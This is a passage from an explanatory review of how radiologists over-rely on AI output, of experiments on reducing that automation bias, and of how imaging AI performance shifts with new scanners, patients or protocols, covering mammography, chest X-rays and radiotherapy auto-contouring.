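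In one experiment, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers judged whether X-rays showed an abnormality. Each person saw three examinations, first without help, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the model, and finally with the model's yes-or-no diagnosis and percentage confidence. Average accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6% when the model was right and fell from 62.3% to 57.5% when it was wrong.

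That loss is small compared with the mammography results. The participants had committed to an answer before they saw the model's output, and they may not have deferred much to a model that was wrong so often. Their trust in the AI, which they rated out of 5, fell by 0.7 in both groups over only three examinations.

The exact figures are hard to rely on. Forty of the 94 participants took part on a mobile phone and only three used a diagnostic workstation, which may partly explain why their unaided accuracy was little better than chance. The final figure, for qualified radiographers facing a wrong diagnosis, is based on 39 decisions. The researchers reported a statistically significant effect only when the model was right.

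### Whether experience protects readers

Four of the experiments compared readers by experience, and in each the least experienced were the most affected by wrong output.

| Experiment | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | "Certainly no aneurysm" at false marks, without AI → with AI | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
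| Pesapane's experiment, from AuntMinnieEurope | Wrong AI answer followed when shown first | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, without AI → with AI | 59.0% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 64.3% |

In the aneurysm experiment, residents and neuroradiologists dismissed the harmless spots equally often when reading without AI, so the residents could recognise them as harmless. They lacked the confidence, or the grounds, to keep to that judgement when the software disagreed. Rosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in pathology, where people with more experience and more confidence in their own ability depended less on the AI. However, those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A reader's confidence in an AI-assisted answer is therefore poor evidence that they reached it independently.

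Most of this evidence concerns outputs that wrongly report something abnormal. Kim and colleagues tested only false marks. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists followed suggestions that were too high more than the others did, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists.

When software misses a disease, experience seems to offer much less protection. The Nottingham readers had a median of 14 years' practice, yet their sensitivity still fell by 32 percentage points. In the older ImageChecker data, the most skilled readers were most clearly harmed on the hardest cancers. This makes sense because knowing what a vessel loop looks like helps a neuroradiologist reject a mark on one, but does not draw the eye to a place with no mark. Skilled readers also have more to lose, because they may be the only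 ones who would have found a faint cancer without the software.

The Nottingham readers had plenty of experience with images but little with the software. In an editorial on that experiment, which Hall quotes, Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, argued that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI system performing well might overlook a change after the system or the mammography machine is updated. None of these experiments followed readers long enough to test that.

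### How far the results carry over to clinical work

Readers saw many AI errors in all these experiments. The AI was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases in the simulated mammography experiment, 28 of 60 in Nottingham, half of the aneurysm scans and nine of the 21 X-ray examinations. Researchers have little choice, because at realistic error rates they would need thousands of readings to see enough mistakes. But readers who meet an error every few minutes may become suspicious, so the experiments may understate the bias in a department where errors are rare. Practice cases with only correct output have the opposite effect, because they build unwarranted trust in the software, and nobody knows which influence is stronger.

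The groups are also very small. Kim and colleagues calculated the sample size they needed in readings, and they had 360, but these came from nine people. Readings by one person tend to resemble each other, so one suggestible resident could shift the result for a group of three. The very experienced group in the simulated mammography experiment has the same problem, since it had five members.

In Pesapane's experiment, the order in which readers saw the image and the output made a difference of only about two percentage points. The ImageChecker readers seem to have been misled even though they were instructed to look at the films first. Readers may not follow such instructions, and later experiments have tested stricter ways of making them commit to an answer.

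With a simulated AI, researchers can attach a wrong answer to any case, even an easy one, and measure how far people defer to it. A real product would probably make few errors on easy cases. The cancers it misses tend to be ones that people also find difficult, so an experiment with a real tool needs people to read the same cases without AI, as in Nottingham, to separate the AI's influence from the difficulty of the image.

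Any count of AI errors also depends on who decides the right answer. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays with a deliberately imperfect AI. Measured against the labels from the X-rays' public dataset, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% when they used the AI. A panel of one radiologist and two residents later judged 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the gain was no longer statistically significant. Whether the students seemed to rely too much on the AI also depended on how the researchers treated the uncertain images.

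Schoolchildren are a poor model for radiologists, but the problem with labels applies to studies of experts too. The aneurysm experiment used the agreement of two neuroradiologists as its reference, and the definitive test, an X-ray examination of the arteries, was available for only one patient. The Nottingham team used pathology or three years of follow-up, which is a much more reliable reference.

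Finally, no patient was waiting for the result. Kim and colleagues thought their readers were probably more thorough than usual, because they had been told to look for aneurysms and did not have a full day's work to finish. For reasons like these, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the evidence of harm from reliance on AI as a signal that needs confirmation. In the randomised trials it covers, AI helped clinicians detect more disease.

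Both bodies of evidence can be right, because the net effect of AI depends on how often the software is wrong. Pesapane's opinion article, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, sets the Nottingham result beside an experiment published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. The hypothetical screening software from earlier misses six of the 60 cancers in 10,000 women. If readers' sensitivity on those six falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Nottingham, they miss about two more cancers than they would without AI. The software's marks would make up for this if they raised sensitivity on the other 54 by 3.6 points. If a new scanner caused the software to miss 18 cancers instead of six, readers would miss nearly six more of those 18 than without AI, and the marks would have to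 raise sensitivity on the remaining 42 by almost 14 points to make up for it.

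## Experiments on ways to reduce automation bias

A useful countermeasure to automation bias must make readers accept fewer wrong AI outputs, keep them using the correct ones, and be quick enough that busy staff don't skip it. Readers who ignored the AI entirely would have no automation bias, but they would also lose the help of its correct outputs. Experiments on readers rarely measure all three requirements together.

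### Reading before seeing the AI output

Someone who searches the whole image before seeing the AI output does so without being influenced by its marks, and someone who has already reached an answer can compare it with the AI's. Experimenters have varied in how strictly they enforce this order.

The ImageChecker researchers told readers to study the films first, but this seems to have failed. In an experiment with 220 American physicians, each participant had to open a chest X-ray on a website before any simulated AI advice appeared. When the advice was wrong, they gave the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time. No group read the same X-rays without advice, so it is unclear how many of the errors the advice caused. Pesapane's team went further and had readers give an answer first, but this hardly reduced the bias.

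Having readers give an answer before they see the AI's output therefore looks like weak protection, since they can still change it afterwards. But a department that logs both answers can count how often the AI changed a reader's mind, and in which direction, which it cannot do from an ordinary correction log.

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial in which readers in the AI group also read each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them. The comparison group had no AI, so the trial cannot show whether the order mattered.

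In AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, researchers who tested how jurors view reading twice acknowledge that it may also take longer. They expect it to reduce anchoring and automation bias, but their reasons are theoretical.

### Boxes on the image and results kept on file

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested two other changes. One was to draw a box around the suspicious area, which lets readers judge it themselves instead of trusting the word "abnormal". The other was to delete the AI result from the patient's file, so that the file doesn't show when a radiologist disagreed with it.

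Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In each of the other three, the researchers supplied the same fake AI results, which were wrong for 12 of the X-rays. They told the radiologists that the results would be kept in two of these sessions and deleted in the other. Only in the final session did they add boxes on the images. They excluded one radiologist who had partly seen through the cover story.

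| Session | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly reported "normal" (4 images) | Unneeded CTs when the AI wrongly reported "abnormal" (8 images) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Deletion significantly reduced unneeded CTs (p = 0.03), but its effect on missed cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The box had a significant effect on missed cancers (p = 0.04) but not on unneeded CTs (p = 0.19), although the paper's key points list both effects. Neither change brought the radiologists' rate of missed cancers close to the 2.7% they had without AI.

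These percentages come from only 20 readings, with five readers and four images, so the box prevented just two or three missed cancers. The session with boxes also always came last, after the radiologists had read the images three times, so practice may explain some of the gain. Oddly, the box reduced misses on images where no box appeared. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved effort on the other images and left readers more attention for these. Readers also found more cancers with the box when the AI was right, so the box did not reduce the benefit of correct AI results.

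The experiment did not measure one drawback of deleting AI results. A department that deletes them cannot later compare them with patient outcomes, so it loses a way to find out how often the software is wrong.

### Fear of blame

Bernstein and colleagues attribute the effect of deletion to liability. A radiologist gains nothing by correctly dismissing a mark, but if the mark was right, the file shows that the radiologist overruled software that had found the disease. Following a false mark usually leads to an extra scan, which is much less likely to end in court. Fear of a lawsuit should therefore mainly cause unneeded follow-up, which is where deletion had its clearer effect. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment voiced the same fear. Nobody in Bernstein's experiment could be sued, so the pressure may well be stronger in practice.

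Michael Bernstein later worked with radiologists and lawyers on an experiment about how jurors see such cases. The team published it in *Nature Health* in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In the experiment, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 282 adults read online about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding in the brain. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse and suffered permanent brain damage.

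In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the AI's flag, and 106 of 142 mock jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read the scan first without AI and then with it, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient. The error and the harm were identical in both versions.

Jurors may have taken the extra reading as a sign of care. AuntMinnie suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, which is a strange explanation because the radiologist contradicted the AI in both versions. According to AJMC, jurors found against the radiologist after two readings at nearly the same rate as in scenarios without AI. Reading first therefore seems only to have removed an extra penalty for overruling a correct AI.

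Earlier research summarised by AJMC found that jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist whose wrong conclusion matched the AI's, especially if the jurors knew how often such systems err. Together, these results give radiologists a reason to agree with the software whatever they see on the scan. Radiologists who believed that reading the scan before seeing the AI's output protected them from liability might be more willing to dismiss its false marks, but an experiment on jurors cannot show whether that happens. It is also unknown whether reading the scan twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the disease too. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that the effects of workflow on accuracy need more research, though he thinks some workflows will probably prove better than others.

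### Explanations

An explanation shows the reader part of why the AI gave its output. If the software reports a lung nodule but its explanation points to a rib, the reader can see the mistake. But an explanation can also make a wrong output more convincing.

An experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, compared two ways of explaining an AI's suggestions. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays, usually with six correct suggestions and two wrong ones. Some saw boxes around the features that had supposedly led to the suggestion, and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease beside the patient's X-ray. When the suggestions were correct, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw an example. When the suggestions were wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

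Physicians also spent less time on the advice when they saw boxes, about 19 seconds instead of 23. They agreed with the AI more quickly with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. The boxes seem to have worked by making agreement easier. This helps most of the time because the AI is usually right, but it doesn't expose the AI's errors. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it provides little evidence on whether either kind is better than none.

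*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) did include groups without explanations and without AI. The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 written cases with CT or MRI images. Three groups received advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. The last column of the table shows the share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists adopted, given as a range where it varied with the quality of the explanation.

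| Form of advice | Model's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who received a ranked list of diagnoses adopted its wrong first entry far more often than those who received a single wrong diagnosis accepted it. This is the opposite of what one would hope, since doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to guard against anchoring. Perhaps a list gives the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives.

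Step-by-step reasoning gave the best overall accuracy, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures give that conclusion little support, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the answer alone. The gain more likely came from correct advice. The model was right in one more case out of 20 when it produced its reasoning, and radiologists who saw the reasoning may have accepted correct diagnoses they would otherwise have rejected. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right, but not when they compared only the cases in which all three answer formats were right or all three were wrong. The rates at which radiologists followed wrong diagnoses are also based on only four to seven cases per format, and the cases were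 not always the same.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a more favourable result. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, and their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the explanations seem to have helped by reducing false alarms.

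An explanation of an AI's output lets radiologists check only the steps it shows. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied radiologists using AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions but not how the AI derived a stage from them. They placed the most trust in the type closest to clinical reasoning, but it required more mental effort.

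Trust is a doubtful measure of whether explanations reduce automation bias. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* found that explanations raised perceived trust in four of seven imaging studies. If explanations also make clinicians trust wrong output more, they could increase automation bias.

### Displayed confidence and uncertainty

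A confidence score is meant to make readers rely on the AI where it is probably right and look harder where it may be wrong. This works only if the score is lower when the AI errs. In the experiment with 220 physicians, the researchers picked the displayed confidence at random, between 65% and 94%, so it could not have helped anyone spot an error. It still influenced the physicians. When the advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the displayed confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low.

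Researchers including Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, presented an AI display for mammograms at the Radiological Society of North America's conference in December 2026. According to Hall (2026) in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, it sorts mammograms into three zones: reliable positive, reliable negative, and uncertain, where radiologists should rely on their own assessment. Mean sensitivity was 95% with this display (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI.

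This appears to be a reader study, since the researchers compared the display with unassisted reading and Bahl called for "larger reader studies". Hall does not give the number of readers or mammograms. The results combine all cases, so they do not show how often readers followed the AI when it was wrong and are only indirect evidence about automation bias. It is puzzling that sensitivity rose so much while specificity and the area under the curve did not differ significantly. Readers may have become more willing to recall women, and the study may have been too small to detect the extra false alarms.

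The negative predictive value also rose, from 66.4% without AI to 94.6% with the display. A value as low as 66.4% means the test set contained a very high share of cancers, so neither figure applies to ordinary screening.

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested uncertainty estimates only on the algorithm. In their strategy, the AI decides alone whether to recall a woman when it is confident, and two radiologists read the remaining mammograms, according to HealthDay's *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload* (2025). The team applied the strategy retrospectively to more than 40,000 examinations. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that it would have reduced workload by 38% with no change in recalls or cancers detected.

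In that test, no radiologist changed a decision after seeing the AI's uncertainty, so the results cannot show whether displaying it would reduce automation bias. The strategy avoids the bias on cases where the AI is confident because no radiologist reads them, but this also means nobody catches the AI's errors in those cases. Distributional shift makes such errors a concern, since the model that Rainey and colleagues tested assigned near-certainty to one of its wrong diagnoses. A display that labelled such a case reliable would steer readers towards the error.

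### Warnings and training

General warnings seem to do little to reduce automation bias. The students in the early simulator experiment had been warned, and many still followed the faulty tool. Bernstein's radiologists heard before each AI session that the system's area under the curve was above 0.85, which implies some errors, and its wrong results still misled them. Neither experiment had an unwarned group for comparison, so the warnings may have helped somewhat. "The AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every image, so a more specific warning might work better. For example, a reader who knows that the software often misses faint distortions knows what to search for.

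Conti and colleagues recommend training in cognitive bias and standard ways of working with AI, but did not test these proposals. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* describes a simulation in which radiologists assessed lung nodules on CT. The researchers compared an informative tutorial with a reflective one, and AI that explained its output with AI that did not. They expected explanations to improve radiologists' understanding of the system, raise their trust in it and make them use its recommendations more often.

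Getting radiologists to use AI more often is a reasonable goal if they have been ignoring good advice, but it is the wrong goal for reducing automation bias. To test whether training reduces that bias, researchers would have to show trained and untrained readers the same wrong AI outputs and count how many each group accepted. They would also have to repeat the test some months later, because a long run of correct outputs could undo what the readers had learned. Training could also use people's own records, for example by showing radiographers how they edit outlines.

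## Measured performance when scanners, patients or protocols change

Training and better displays may help readers catch more of an AI system's errors. The number of errors the system makes depends partly on the department's scanners, patients and protocols.

### How researchers measure a loss

In external validation, researchers test a model on images from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Developers often test only internally, on images held back from the same collection as the training data. Those images come from the same scanners and wards, so a model that depends on local details will still do well. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* describes relying on internal tests as a common reason why weak performance at other hospitals goes unnoticed.

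A before-and-after comparison measures an AI system's performance in one department before and after an equipment change. The patients may change at the same time, so it helps to check whether human readers' performance on the same images also changed.

Subgroup analysis splits one set of results by scanner, age or another feature. It needs a lot of data because cancers are rare in screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

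The choice of measure can also hide a drop in performance. The area under the curve (AUC), which runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect ranking, depends only on the order of the scores. If a new detector raised every score by 0.1, the AUC would stay the same, but many more healthy women would score above a fixed threshold for recall.

### Shortcut learning in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

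The same model had an AUC of 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. It did better on the two sets combined because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays counted as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model uses a feature that predicts the answer in its training data but is not a sign of the disease. Training adjusts a model so that its predictions match the labels, and the model can use any feature that improves the match. X-rays contain many traces of where they came from, such as the metal token that staff place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. Zech and colleagues trained a second model to identify which institution an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

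Once a model can recognise Mount Sinai's images, it can match the labels better by giving all those images higher scores. This also improves its results on an internal test, because the link between hospital and disease holds in the held-back images too. The link is absent at a third hospital, so the apparent gain in accuracy disappears there.

To test this explanation, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, with half from each institution. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how these cases were divided between the institutions.

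| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC, same two institutions | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model with the worst internal result had the best result in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each figure in the last column could be off by about 0.09 either way. But the gap between internal and external results was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets and absent for the balanced one.

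A model trained for a single hospital can still have this problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different makers, and a model correctly identified which of the two departments each of 6,254 images came from. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use the machine type as a shortcut for predicting it. The archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the images.

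External validation can miss shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube in the chest, and a model may learn to recognise the tube rather than the collapsed lung itself. Such a model could do well in every hospital that uses chest tubes, yet miss a collapsed lung in a newly arrived patient who has no tube yet.

In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that models for COVID-19 also had high accuracy on images from sources in the training data but poor accuracy on images from other sources. They attribute the gap to features such as differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning. If most images of infected patients come from one source and most images of uninfected patients from another, a model can tell the two groups apart by recognising the source instead of the disease.

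Performance can also fall within one institution. In Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues' *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second collection ran almost a year longer, but the two periods overlapped, so time may not fully explain the difference.

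### Recall thresholds on new mammography machines

In mammography, the more common problem has been a recall threshold that is no longer appropriate. Researchers in north-east Scotland ran Mia, a commercial product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 past screening examinations. Its AUC was 0.95, but at the company's preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several makers' machines, including Hologic's, but had not evaluated it on the Hologic model that the service used.

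The company then set a threshold from local data, but Mia's recall rate was higher after a software upgrade that four of the five mammography machines had received at different dates. The monthly rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% afterwards.

There is unusually good evidence that the upgrade caused the jump in Mia's recall rate. The rate jumped on each machine at that machine's own upgrade date, so a change in the region's patients is an unlikely explanation. Mia itself was unchanged, and the first human reader's sensitivity and specificity hardly changed. With one threshold for each software version, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%, still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%. The stricter thresholds also reduced the number of screen-detected cancers that Mia flagged in the test data, from 298 to 277 of 303.

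Kelly and colleagues, many of them at Google, set thresholds for Google's mammography software using data from about 2016. In the winter of 2023–24, they ran it at two London screening services without showing its output to the staff reading the mammograms. The software flagged far more women for recall than the researchers had intended, so they reset the thresholds after about two weeks.

| Service | AI recall rate, first threshold | AI recall rate, new threshold | First human reader |
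|---|---|---|---|
| North-east Scotland | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| London, service 1 | 11.3% | 6.7% | 3.8%, then 4.7% |
| London, service 2 | 12.3% | 10.0% | 5.3%, then 4.7% |

The Scottish figures come from the 45,444 examinations that the company had not used to set the new thresholds. In London, the target was for the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The first service narrowly met this target and the second did not.

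The AUC in London was 0.98, the same as on the older data, so the software still ranked the women's images well. Kelly and colleagues point to newer machines, a different mix of cases and human readers who had become more selective. In their older data, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine, the Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The Scottish service also used the Selenia Dimensions, so software from two developers recalled too many women on the same type of machine.

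An unexpected rise in recalls is hard to overlook. If radiologists had acted on Mia's output, the assessment clinics would have filled up within days. A shift that lowers the scores does not overload the clinics, because the software marks fewer images.

### A machine on which the software missed cancers

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found a shift of this kind in a Swiss screening programme. They ran ProFound AI, a commercial product from iCAD that gives each mammogram a score, on 22,673 mammograms from three machines. They first applied one score threshold to all three machines, then chose the best threshold for each. The cancers in the table are those the programme's radiologists had found.

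| Machine | Women flagged, shared threshold | Cancers flagged | Women flagged, own threshold | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 60 of 62 | 12.9% | 58 of 62 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 21 of 33 | 8.4% | 25 of 33 |
| GE | 22.7% | 18 of 20 | 17.2% | 18 of 20 |

With the shared threshold, the software missed 12 of the 33 cancers on the Philips machine, but only two on each of the others. With a lower threshold, it detected four of those 12. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same mammograms they tested them on, so the results with separate thresholds probably overstate the software's performance somewhat.

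An iCAD executive told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the result. The Philips images were good enough for radiologists, whose sensitivity on them was 94.3%. Blum and colleagues conclude that a department may have to stop using AI on some machines.

The scores could also mislead radiologists who see them. Half the cancers on the Philips machine scored 28 or less. On the Siemens machine, a quarter of all mammograms scored 21 or more, nearly all of them from healthy women. A radiologist who has learned on the Siemens machine that scores in the twenties rarely indicate cancer could dismiss a cancer on the Philips one.

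Image acquisition settings also affect performance. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) covers 28,278 mammograms and the best 11 models from a public competition. When the X-ray exposure was higher by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the specificity of the models' combined output was 4.5 percentage points lower, while the radiologists' specificity did not change significantly. With greater breast compression, there was a small loss for radiologists and none for the AI. Radiologists may therefore see nothing wrong with images on which the software is producing more false alarms. The medical physics expert, who knows when exposure settings change, is better placed to anticipate this problem.

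### Mammography tools that held up

Performance does not always fall at new sites. In the larger, retrospective part of their study, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software on mammograms from 115,973 women at five British services with different working practices. It flagged 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.5 for the first reader, but recalled more women (6.5% against 5.5%). It performed about as well on Siemens and GE machines as on most Hologic ones. These figures include cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later, so they measure more than agreement with the original readers.

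A change in patients can also affect human readers more than software. Among women at their first screening, who had no earlier images for comparison, the first reader recalled 11.8%, while the software recalled 7.1% and found slightly more cancers.

In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma and Ng (2023) simulated using AI as one of two readers on 275,900 mammograms. They concluded that AI could maintain or improve the standard of care across different screening programmes, machines and countries. Ng worked for Kheiron, whose product did so badly in Scotland at its first threshold. The two results need not conflict, because a product can do well on many machines and still have an unsuitable threshold for one that its maker has not tested.

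### Auto-contouring on unfamiliar patients and scans

Staff have to find auto-contouring failures by checking the outlines, because there is no recall rate that could suddenly triple and alert them. The Royal College of Radiologists lists common types of failure.

| Type of failure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Similar or contrasting density | A distant organ of similar density included; gas in the bowel left out |
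| Wrong length | Only part of the spinal cord or oesophagus outlined; the brainstem overlapping the spinal cord |
| Distortion by a tumour | An oesophagus that a tumour in the chest has displaced or invaded |
| Metal and image artefacts | Hip replacements, dental work |
| Unusual anatomy or position | Joined (horseshoe) kidneys, earlier bowel surgery or hysterectomy, a curved spine, a child, an unfamiliar treatment position |
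| Processing faults | Missing slices, holes, detached fragments |
| Small structures | The cochlea or optic nerve, where a small deviation is a significant error |

Some of these failures can happen in any patient. An outline of the spinal cord may stop too early on an ordinary scan, because the cord looks much the same a few slices further down and only the protocol determines where the outline should end. The failures with tumours, metal and unusual anatomy result from distributional shift. Metal replaces normal anatomy and produces streaks across the scan that can hide nearby organs.

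Children's organs differ from adults' in size, proportions and the amount of fat between them. The College notes that this fat affects auto-contouring because it provides a visible border between organs that otherwise look alike on CT. Auto-contouring performance may therefore also change among adults, for example if a department starts treating patients with more advanced disease who have lost a lot of weight.

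Organs move under gravity, so their location depends on how the patient is lying. If a department starts treating some patients on their fronts, software trained only on patients lying on their backs will process scans that show bowel and breast tissue in places its training data didn't include.

Changes to the CT protocol are easier to miss than a new scanner, whose images a department will normally evaluate before using it. The College warns that a department may upgrade its image reconstruction software without considering the effect on auto-contouring. Slice thickness can also matter, especially for small structures. The lens of the eye is about 1 cm across, so it appears on about five 2 mm slices but only two 5 mm slices.

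Software trained on one type of scan should not be used to outline structures on another. Brightness on CT follows a fixed scale of density, so bone is always bright, whereas brightness on MRI depends on the scanner's settings, and the hard outer layer of bone is dark. The College advises departments that plan prostate treatment from MRI alone to use software trained on MRI and to check the outlines on MRI. For online adaptive radiotherapy, the training images should come from the treatment machine, because its images may look quite different from a planning CT.

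Planning radiotherapy from MRI alone can also introduce errors. MRI does not measure the density that planning software needs to calculate dose, so other software must generate a CT-like image from the MRI. If that software has never processed a metal implant or a large pocket of bowel gas, it could assign the wrong density there. The calculated dose would then be wrong even if every outline were correct, and staff would have no real CT to compare with the generated image. Automatic planning carries a similar risk, because a tool that predicts dose from earlier patients' plans would be unreliable if the department had since changed its prescription or technique.

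Auto-contouring has also performed well in local tests. *How smart is artificial intelligence in organs delineation?* (Strolin, Santoro and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial MVision product on 111 patients at a hospital in Bologna. The scans came from two makes of scanner, with slices 2 to 5 mm thick, and 20 patients had received contrast dye. Of the doctors' ratings, 87% were in the top two of five grades, which meant the outlines needed minor editing or none. The median time per patient fell from 25 minutes for manual outlining to 12 minutes with the software, including corrections.

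The product failed to draw 11 of roughly 1,045 expected structures (about 1%), though missing outlines are easy to notice. The omissions included three eye lenses, four seminal vesicles and the head of one femur.

The average rating ranged from 4.9 for the chest to 3.7 for the female pelvis, where the software also saved the least time. The pelvic result comes from only ten patients. The youngest patient in the test was 32, so the test provides no evidence about children.

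Strolin and colleagues also found that doctors agreed with each other more closely when they edited the software's outlines than when they drew their own. They count this as a benefit, and consistency is useful, but anchoring would also increase agreement. Doctors who all start from the same outline and change it too little will agree even where it is wrong.

### Detecting a shift without known answers

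A missed breast cancer may not be discovered for years, so a department that waits for confirmed diagnoses will detect a distributional shift too late for many patients. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of shift that are available immediately.

The simplest measure is the output rate, the share of patients the software flags. Kelly and colleagues used it in London because no outcomes were available yet after two weeks. It reveals large shifts quickly. If a service screens 500 women a week and the software normally flags 6% of them, the weekly count will usually fall between 20 and 40 by chance alone. A threefold rise, to 90, would be obvious in the first week, but a rise to 8%, or 40 women, could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

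The output rate barely changes when screening software misses more cancers, because nearly all the women it flags are healthy. The hypothetical screening software from earlier flags 551 of 10,000 women, including 54 of the 60 with cancer. If it missed another 20 cancers, its sensitivity would fall from 90% to 57%, but its output rate would fall only from 5.5% to 5.3%. Monitoring the rate would have revealed the problem on the Swiss Philips machine only because healthy women's scores fell there too.

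A change in the rate may also reflect a change in the patients. Comparing the software with human readers helps distinguish the two explanations, as it did in Scotland. This works only if the readers have not seen the AI's output, because it could influence their decisions.

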